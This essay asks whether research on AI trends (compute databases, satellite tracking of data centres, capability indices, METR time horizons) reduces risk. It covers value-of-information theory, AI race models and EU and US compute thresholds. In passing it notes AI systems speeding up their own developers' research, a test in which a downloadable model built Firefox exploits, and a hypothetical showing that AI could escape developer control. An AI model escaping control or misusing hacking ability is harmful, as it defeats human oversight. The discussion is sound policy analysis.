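# Is Research on AI Trends a High-Leverage Way to Reduce AI Risk?

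## What is AI trends research, and what would make it high-leverage?

AI trends research collects data on AI's inputs, capabilities and effects over time and extrapolates from it. Researchers estimate how much computation went into each model, measure data centres from satellite photographs, score models on the same tests and survey how people use them. Much of the money and many of the people came from the AI safety community, in the belief that society will handle AI more safely if it can see where AI is heading. People dispute whether that belief is right and whether the same people and money would reduce more risk elsewhere.

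### What the work produces

The longest-running product of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, is a public database of more than 3,500 machine learning models going back to 1950. For as many models as possible, it gives the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Some developers publish that figure. When a developer doesn't, Epoch's staff estimate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the type of chips and how long they ran. They label each estimate as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. An estimate of 10^25 FLOP with the factor-of-30 label, "speculative", is compatible with anything from about 3×10^23 to 3×10^26.

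The data-centre tracker works from the outside in. Chips give off heat, the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, and satellites can photograph it. Epoch's staff count the cooling units and their fans, estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and then compute the power available to the computers:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

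At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But its first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was badly wrong. Staff got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because they had applied the model for cooling towers to a different kind of equipment. Epoch AI now expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its tracker launched with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) and now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the tracker covers only about 45% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%.

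Measuring capabilities is harder, since any one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by combining Epoch AI's results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

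$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Fitting all the results at once yields every capability and every difficulty together, provided that enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. The scale itself is arbitrary: Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models mean anything. The current record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. One weakness carries over from the underlying tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index will then overrate it.

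The time-horizon chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and expresses capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives each AI model the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needed. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. For OpenAI's o3 it was around 110 minutes, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses this common confusion first in its list of questions. By May 2026 the task set had become too easy for the best models,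 and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Forecasts extrapolate series like these. Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ each year. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that newly added AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, which means it grows about 2.5 times in a year and about 6 times in two years if the trend holds. Most of the work is in judging whether it will hold. For *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch's analysts examined what could stop the growth in computing power, electricity and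 training data before 2030. They judged that each bottleneck could probably be overcome, and then extrapolated performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction (Epoch AI, 2026).

All of this falls under what Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* calls drivers (the inputs) and progress (the capabilities). A third kind of work, on impacts, covers AI's effects on the economy and on people's behaviour. It is younger and more varied. Recent examples in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, include a finding that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and an estimate that there could soon be up to 2 billion AI agents.

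### Neighbouring fields

AI trends research studies how fast some quantity is changing across many systems. It differs from testing a single model for danger, though the two share methods and staff. A danger test checks whether the model could, for example, break into a computer network, which bears on whether its developer should release it.

METR does both. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as a group of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, whose founders left another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to provide credible outside evaluations of leading models. Each point on its chart comes from testing one model, and METR tends to prioritize models whose scores will feed into an assessment of autonomy-related risks. Epoch has moved in the same direction. Its researchers recently had GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, build working attacks on six recent versions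 of Firefox for about $1,000 each. This was a danger test, but they presented it as evidence of a trend, the spread of advanced hacking ability.

Judgmental forecasters weigh whatever seems relevant and state a probability, rather than fitting a line and extending it as trend analysts do. The main organisation in this field is the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, did much of the early research on what makes forecasts accurate. The institute's founding statement, *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute*, acknowledged that forecasting "has yet to realize its potential as a tool to inform decision-making". Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant for a standing panel of AI experts who forecast capabilities, adoption and economic effects, much the same quantities that Epoch measures. Some forecasters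 also combine the two methods. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability, told Epoch AI that he had used the ECI to set the rate of software progress in his group's model.

### Epoch's change of purpose

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering data on AI models. When its founders announced it as an organisation in 2022, they said it would clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. They said this work was for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers with decisions to make about AI strategy.

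Three years later, in *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, described a broader mission of improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. He wrote that staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would benefit society, and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral on this question". It would carry on with projects that advance or slow AI as long as their primary purpose was public understanding. Some alumni have founded the safety group Apollo Research, and others Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. Epoch's audience has also widened to include investors, whom it lists among the intended readers of its data-centre tracker. Its paying clients in 2025 included Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates alongside the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office.

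A donor who supports Epoch in order to reduce risk is funding work that, as a matter of policy, does not aim to reduce risk, so any reduction has to come from what readers do with the data. This may still be a good use of money. Sevilla is betting that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, and neutrality may earn Epoch a hearing that an advocacy group wouldn't get. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that all camps in Washington trust its work, though she was answering Epoch's own survey of people who benefit from that work.

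### What "high-leverage" means

Leverage is the risk reduced per unit of money or labour, compared with other uses of the same resources. Two other ideas are easily confused with leverage, and an example about a beach shows how they differ.

Suppose five lifeguards pull 40 drowning swimmers out of the sea in a summer. Without the lifeguards, other bathers would have saved 10 of the 40. The team's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is 30 lives, or six per guard. The town then hires a sixth guard. She pulls out seven people, but her colleagues would have reached six of them. Her marginal impact, what one more guard adds, is one life. If the town could have saved two lives by spending her salary on swimming lessons, hiring her was the lower-leverage choice, even though the team as a whole is worth having.

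The same gap can exist in trends research. The existing databases could be extremely valuable even if one more analyst would add almost nothing to them. But a new analyst could also add a lot by measuring something important that everyone else has neglected.

### The chain from a measurement to lower risk

Trend data reduces AI risk only if the measurement is accurate, someone believes it, a decision changes as a result, and the changed decision lowers risk. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a good case for examining how each condition can fail.

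METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration, probably, to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the estimate may be too high because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also said the estimate might be too low, since automating more research tasks could speed things up further. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues more generally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks greatly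 overstate what models can do in real research. If the true figure is near 1.3, anyone who acts on "twice as fast" is responding to a much larger acceleration than the one that occurred.

Getting readers to believe a finding is a separate problem. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which a cautious reader could reasonably decline to do. Still, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the finding changed the minds of experts who had thought recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which builds better AI again) was further off. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates because he had expected roughly this result, and even an accurate finding adds little for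 readers who already hold the view.

The study had an obvious decision to affect. Anthropic plans to have specific protections against theft, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, reads the new report as showing that they have. If Anthropic agrees, the protections are due. If it interprets the threshold differently, or would have installed the same protections by the same date anyway, the study will have changed nothing at this step.

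Even if the protections arrive sooner, they might not stop a determined thief, in which case the changed decision would do little to improve safety. Publication could also raise the risk if a competitor reads about the speed-up and copies the methods. Anthropic cited a similar concern as its reason for the redactions, saying that the details could accelerate other developers.

Because all four links have to hold, their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each link independently had an even chance of holding, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen. The weakest link also matters most for deciding what to work on. For example, raising the chance that a measurement is accurate from 90% to 95% would improve the product by about 6%, while raising the chance that the measurement changes a decision from 5% to 10% would double it. But a public dataset starts a separate chain for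 each reader with a decision to make, so it could still be worthwhile even if the odds for any single reader are poor.

Critics of trends research make three main objections. The first is that the data changes few decisions, because the most important decision-makers respond mostly to other pressures. The second is that charts of rapid progress, which Wall Street now studies closely, excite investors and draw more money into AI. The third is that benchmarks and scaling studies help developers build more powerful systems sooner.

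## When is better information about AI worth having?

The objection that trend data changes few decisions has an exact form in decision theory. The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the best choice after seeing it, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it:

$$\text{value of information} = E_z\big[\max_a E[U(a) \mid z]\big] - \max_a E[U(a)]$$

Here $a$ is a possible action, $U(a)$ is its payoff and $z$ is what the evidence turns out to be. The calculation averages over all possible values of $z$ because the decision-maker has to judge whether the evidence is worth getting before seeing it.

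### A funder with two options

Suppose a funder must choose between work that helps soon, such as tightening security at today's AI companies, and work that takes longer to help, such as training new researchers. The better choice depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. The benefits in this example are invented and measured in arbitrary units of risk reduced.

| | Timelines are short | Timelines are long |
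|---|---|---|
| Fast-payoff work | 10 | 4 |
| Slow-payoff work | 2 | 9 |

The funder thinks short and long timelines are equally likely. Fast work then has an expected value of (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and slow work (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5, so without further evidence she funds fast work.

Suppose someone could tell her whether timelines are short or long. Half the time she would learn that they are short, fund fast work and get 10. The other half she would learn that they are long, fund slow work and get 9. The average is 9.5, so perfect information is worth 2.5 to her, and no study of timelines can be worth more than that.

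Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether timelines are short or long. If it points to short timelines, she should think them 80% likely, and fast work is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If it points to long timelines, slow work is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6. Both results are equally likely beforehand, so her expected payoff is 8.2 and the study is worth 1.2.

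If the study is right only 60% of the time and points to long timelines, fast work is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 and slow work is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2, so she still funds fast work. Because she makes the same choice whatever the study finds, her expected payoff stays at 7 and the study is worth nothing to her, even though it is real evidence and she was right to update on it.

Slow work becomes the better option only when the probability of short timelines falls below 5/13, or about 38%. If she starts from even odds, only a study with more than about 62% accuracy could bring her below that threshold. Her starting point matters as much as the accuracy. Had she begun 90% confident of short timelines, even the 80%-accurate study would have been worthless, because a result against short timelines would have lowered her confidence only to 69%.

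Weak evidence can still be worth having, though, because the value of a dataset depends partly on what else its readers have seen. Two independent studies, each 60% accurate, would both point to long timelines about a quarter of the time. When they did, the probability of short timelines would fall to 31%, which is low enough to make her switch. The pair is worth 0.26, although either study alone is worth zero.

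Health economists routinely do the same arithmetic. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) write in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that information "only has value if it changes the decision". In their worked example, a health authority will adopt a clean-transport policy only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 800, so the authority would turn the policy down. Learning that the true figure is 300 would gain nothing because the decision would stay the same, but learning that it is 700 would lead the authority to adopt the policy, a gain of 200 strokes prevented beyond the break-even point. Jackson and colleagues average such gains over the whole range and, for an actual study, subtract its cost.

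Few AI forecasts would do well on this test, according to a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a particular decision, and that AI forecasts mostly haven't been. For example, one tournament included a question on how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. Questions about whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed would be closer to a real choice. This objection is weaker for a public database with many readers, but some of those readers still have to be close to changing a decision, and how many funders are that close is an empirical question.

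### When rivals read the same evidence

The funder could never lose by looking at a free study if only she saw it, because she could always ignore it. If other people see it too, their responses could leave her worse off.

Imagine that one farmer's crop does well in wet summers and another's does well in dry ones. Before the season, both would agree that whoever has the good year will compensate the other. But if a perfect weather forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer with the good year ahead has no reason to sign. Beforehand, both farmers would have preferred that nobody publish the forecast, even though it was free. Economists name this effect after Jack Hirshleifer, who formalised it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). However, a farmer who knows what weather is coming can also plant for it. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the US National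 Bureau of Economic Research, combines the two effects and sets out when the lost insurance outweighs the better preparation.

When each person's best move is to do more of what others are doing, people also give public evidence more weight than private evidence of the same quality, because they know everyone else has seen it. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) shows that people in this situation react more strongly to errors in a public signal than to errors in a private one. A mistake in a famous chart could therefore do more damage than the same mistake in a private memo.

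For AI risk, the main concern is that better information could make a race more dangerous. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If a company cuts corners on safety because it has learned how close its competitors are, accurate information has made everyone less safe.

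### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and some maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

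A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while one with $e = 1$ regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum capability, $\mu$, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If $\mu$ is 10, abandoning every precaution helps a team only as much as raising its capability by a tenth of the full range. If $\mu$ is well below 1, recklessness matters more than skill.

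Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

The case where everyone knows everything comes down to a short calculation. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects $(1 - e)s$. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever

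$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

So the leader can't be any safer than $\Delta / e$, its lead divided by the level of enmity, and still be sure of winning. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead is at least as large as $e$, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

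When a team knows only its own capability, it can't respond to how close its rival is. With two teams, the equilibrium safety level is $c/(1 + e)$, up to a maximum of 1. A strong team expects to win and gives up some of its advantage to take precautions, while a weak team suspects that it's behind and neglects safety. But a weak team wins only when its rival is even weaker, which limits how often a reckless team builds the AI.

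For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity $e$ | Importance of skill $\mu$ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The gap in the top two rows comes from how often each kind of dangerous race occurs as $\mu$ grows. If capabilities are public, a race is dangerous when the two teams are close together, and the probability of that falls in proportion to $1/\mu$. If capabilities are private, a race is dangerous when both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls much faster, in proportion to $1/\mu^2$.

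The third row is an exception to the paper's well-known finding that information is dangerous. When enmity is moderate and skill counts for little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A team that doesn't much mind losing has no reason to cut corners once it can see it has lost, but it might cut them in the hope of winning if it didn't know.

In this model, teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, never create more risk than teams that know their own or everyone's. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. AI companies now test their own models constantly, and trends researchers can't undo what the companies learn from that. The relevant comparison for trends researchers is therefore between companies that know only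 their own position and companies that also know their rivals'.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins. That gives tiny advantages enormous importance, and much of the danger of public information comes from two closely matched teams fighting over tiny advantages. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the outcome partly a matter of luck. With two states whose scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

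$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

(Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) They call $m$ the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if $m$ is 1, 65% if $m$ is 6 and 99% if $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Whether public information is safer than private information depends partly on how much luck affects who wins. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information safer when $m$ was below about 6, where luck matters more, and more dangerous above that. Closely matched rivals who can see each other have the most to gain from a small cut in safety. As luck plays a larger part, the same cut raises the chance of winning much less, so both quickly become more careful. Rivals who can't see each other are usually less closely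 matched, and their incentives change more slowly.

Making capabilities public may do little harm even in a very decisive race. With the same enmity and $\mu$, Armstrong's formulas, which leave no room for luck, give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. So knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger in some races but not in others, and the size of the effect varies a great deal.

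The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of public or private information with a large or small gap. Their most useful case for trends researchers is the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing evidence, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public counts might have prevented some of that build-up. Sputnik is an example in the opposite direction, because a public Soviet success revealed a close race and led President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, to prioritise the delayed American satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret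 without setting off a race. But researchers who already had the theory chose these four cases, and Sputnik mostly led to haste rather than global danger.

A recent experiment offers evidence on whether people give up when they can see that they're behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on pairs of people who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players chose unsafe moves more often when they were behind, and also after their opponent had just made one. If companies behave like this, showing a company how far behind it is could make it more reckless, which would weaken the best argument for publishing.

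The result is fragile, though. It comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their preregistered hypotheses failed. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest regressions. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment doesn't compare public with private information. The players risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for everyone.

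Theoretical results on laggards are also mixed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivalry is only moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. If the rivals are deeply hostile, the laggard may not wait.

Trend data can also affect a race regardless of who is ahead, because a smooth chart of capability against computing power suggests that effort turns into progress predictably, and readers may come to think the race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily and continued despite Edward Teller's fear that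 a test might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add to the risk. On this argument, an overconfident trend line is worse than one whose wide error bars reflect the real uncertainty, even if both have the same slope.

### Publication or a private briefing

Nobody knows the values of $m$, $e$ and $\mu$ for the AI industry, so these models can't settle whether to publish a particular finding. But they do suggest asking what a racing company would learn from the finding.

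Competitors learn very little from most published benchmark scores, because once a model is on sale they can buy access and test it themselves. Regulators, funders and journalists learn more, because they lack the staff to test every model. Publishing the scores therefore helps cautious actors more than reckless ones. Competitors can learn more from evidence gathered inside a company. For example, they had no way to measure the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, and if they thought they were level with Anthropic, the finding gives them a reason to hurry.

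Publication also looks better when companies or governments overestimate their rivals, as the US Air Force did, because the truth removes a reason to rush. It looks better, too, when enmity is moderate, when the leader is far ahead, and when the evidence is about danger rather than position. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors take more care, or at least no less, when a disaster would harm them more. A convincing public demonstration that AI systems can escape their developers' control should therefore make competitors more careful if they believe it, whereas a ranking of companies by months behind the leader gives each of them a target.

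A chart of AI trends could raise the risk of catastrophe if it leads investors to back several new companies, even when the existing companies learn nothing from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms makes the race faster and more likely to end in catastrophe.

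Where publication looks harmful, an analyst can brief the people who need the finding and nobody else. The comparison is simple enough to write down. Let $B$ be the reduction in risk if cautious readers see the finding in public, $f$ the fraction of that reduction that a private briefing would achieve, and $H$ the increase in risk when rivals react to publication. Publishing is better only if

$$B - H > fB, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad H < (1 - f)B$$

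If a single regulator could deliver 80% of the benefit, publication is worthwhile only when the harm from rivals is less than a fifth of $B$. If the benefit is spread over hundreds of readers whom the analyst couldn't identify, $f$ is close to zero, and publication is worthwhile unless the harm is nearly as large as the benefit. Publication is also worthwhile whenever publicity would make the rivals more careful, since $H$ is then negative.

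It matters a lot who is briefed. Telling one company that a competitor is just behind it recreates the dangerous case in private. A government is a safer audience for findings about companies at home than for findings about a rival superpower, because it is itself racing the rival. *The IAEA Solution* models a more ambitious form of selective disclosure, in which the leader shares some technical knowledge and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of development in return. Such a pact works only if both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it.

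Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a private briefing, and people who weren't briefed will keep any false belief that rivals are ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance can be safer, but they note that secrecy can also hinder the trust competitors need to reach an agreement. An analyst can often avoid choosing between full disclosure and secrecy by publishing the industry total and giving the company-by-company breakdown to a regulator. The total is enough for a funder deciding between fast and slow work, and it doesn't show any company how close its nearest rival is.

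## Has trend data improved the thresholds in AI rules?

Several AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so these thresholds are a good place to look for decisions that trend data has changed. Epoch AI keeps the best-known public record of training compute, but the documents mostly don't support the idea that lawmakers used it to choose the original thresholds. The data has been more useful for showing how quickly those thresholds go out of date.

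### Why lawmakers count operations

Tests can show what a model can do only once it exists, but a developer's legal duties to secure the model and assess its risks should start sooner. Developers know the training compute earlier, because they have to reserve the chips before training begins. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold.

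Compute also tracks capability fairly well. Bas (2023) made this argument in *RCG Position Paper*, a set of recommendations to the Act's negotiators, and added that compute is easy to measure and monitor. He also had a political reason, which was that a rule that reaches only a handful of companies can demand more of them because smaller firms have less cause to object.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Other tests | Status |
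|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Separate line for very large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Commission can add models below the line | In force |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Starts January 2027 |

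Each rule imposes different duties on developers whose models exceed its threshold. The American order made them report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

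The revenue tests spare start-ups and universities, and anyone can apply them using company accounts, without trend data. But a start-up with no product and several billion dollars from investors could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid the heavier duties.

### Where the numbers came from

The American order did not explain how either of its thresholds was chosen, and both were meant to stand only until the Secretary of Commerce wrote proper definitions. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time. According to Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, its researchers checked the biological threshold against their data and found one protein model above it. They also found the order ambiguous about models fine-tuned on biological data or trained on a mixture of data. This analysis helped readers understand a rule that officials had already written.

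The origin of the European threshold is better documented. In October 2023, Bas suggested 10^24 FLOP and cited Epoch's database, which then had seven models above that level. So at least one lobbying paper gave the negotiators Epoch's data before they chose a threshold, but in support of a figure they didn't adopt.

On 28 November the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It set the compute threshold at 10^26 and proposed a second presumption, based on reach, for any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Neither the article nor the presidency's explanation of it cites a source for the compute figure.

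Nine days later the figure was 10^25. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports this, citing Euractiv, whose reporters had seen the new text. The negotiations were tense because France and Germany had argued against regulating general-purpose models at all, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Europe's co-legislators are pulling out all stops to reach an agreement* describes the deal on these models as close to a compromise the Commission had proposed. The lower figure may therefore have come from the Commission, though this doesn't explain why the Commission would have preferred it.

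The Commission gave little public explanation for its choice of threshold. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that officials, at a press conference after the deal, said they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. They also said that the question of whether any existing model met it hadn't come up, and that companies were best placed to work that out for themselves. Officials who had used a list of models to set the threshold would have known which ones were above it. They may just have been reluctant to name companies, but given their answer, it seems unlikely that they took the number from Epoch's database.

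The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, cites Epoch next to the European threshold of 10^25 to support a statement that training a model at that threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The cited study of training costs was published in 2024, so it can't have informed the choice of threshold, which negotiators had settled on in December 2023. Some writers nevertheless use the page as evidence that Epoch's research informed the threshold.

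Trend data could still have influenced the thresholds without leaving a public trace. Epoch's staff advised the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, during 2023. In their report for that year, they claimed "a direct impact on government policies", but not that they had helped choose 10^25 or 10^26. The documents show only that the data was available and that some participants had probably seen it.

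Better data might not have settled the matter, because lawmakers would still have had to decide how many models the threshold should cover. The day after the negotiators' final session began to produce a deal, Hacker (2023) called 10^25 too high because it covered only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. He took the count from a study by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Someone who wanted to regulate only the very largest models could have used the same count to defend the threshold.

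The most likely source of the 10^26 threshold in state laws is the federal order. California's legislature used the figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and again in SB 53. New York uses it too. A provisional figure with no published derivation therefore seems to have stayed in use after the order that introduced it ended.

### How quickly a fixed line ages

Trend data becomes much more useful once a line exists. Suppose the compute behind the largest models grows fivefold a year, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020. The time it takes to grow tenfold is then

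$$12 \times \frac{\log 10}{\log 5} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

If the world's largest model is exactly at the threshold, the largest model 17 months later will have ten times its compute, and the largest after 34 months will have a hundred times its compute. The tenfold drop in the threshold during those nine days of negotiation was therefore equivalent to less than a year and a half of growth. If legislators leave a threshold unchanged for several years, its exact starting point doesn't matter very much.

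The EU rules became enforceable in August 2026, about 32 months after the political agreement. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would have grown about 70-fold in that time.

The number of models above a given compute threshold grows too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates the total computing power available for training and running AI models, then divides the training part among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, both with 90% confidence. It also forecasts that the number above any fixed threshold will rise faster each year.

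These ranges are wide, and the medians are probably too low because the pattern of model sizes comes from a database of notable models, which leaves out many others. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute between large and small models roughly as they did before 2024. But a regulator deciding how many staff to hire doesn't need much precision. The low end of the range for the European threshold is more than a hundred models, while Hacker counted about four in 2023.

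*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also tests a threshold that moves with the size of the largest model. A rule that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest one at the time of release would apply to about 15 models a year, and that number would stay roughly stable. A rule that covered models within a factor of about three would apply to about seven a year.

A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady without new legislation, but developers would be less certain whether the rules applied to them. A developer would need to know how much compute went into its largest competitor's model, which the competitor may keep secret. Someone would have to publish an official estimate, and if it was off by a factor of 10, as some of Epoch's may be, the threshold would be off by the same factor.

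### Whether to raise the line or lower it

Trend data alone isn't enough to decide whether an old threshold should be raised, because that also depends on what the threshold is for.

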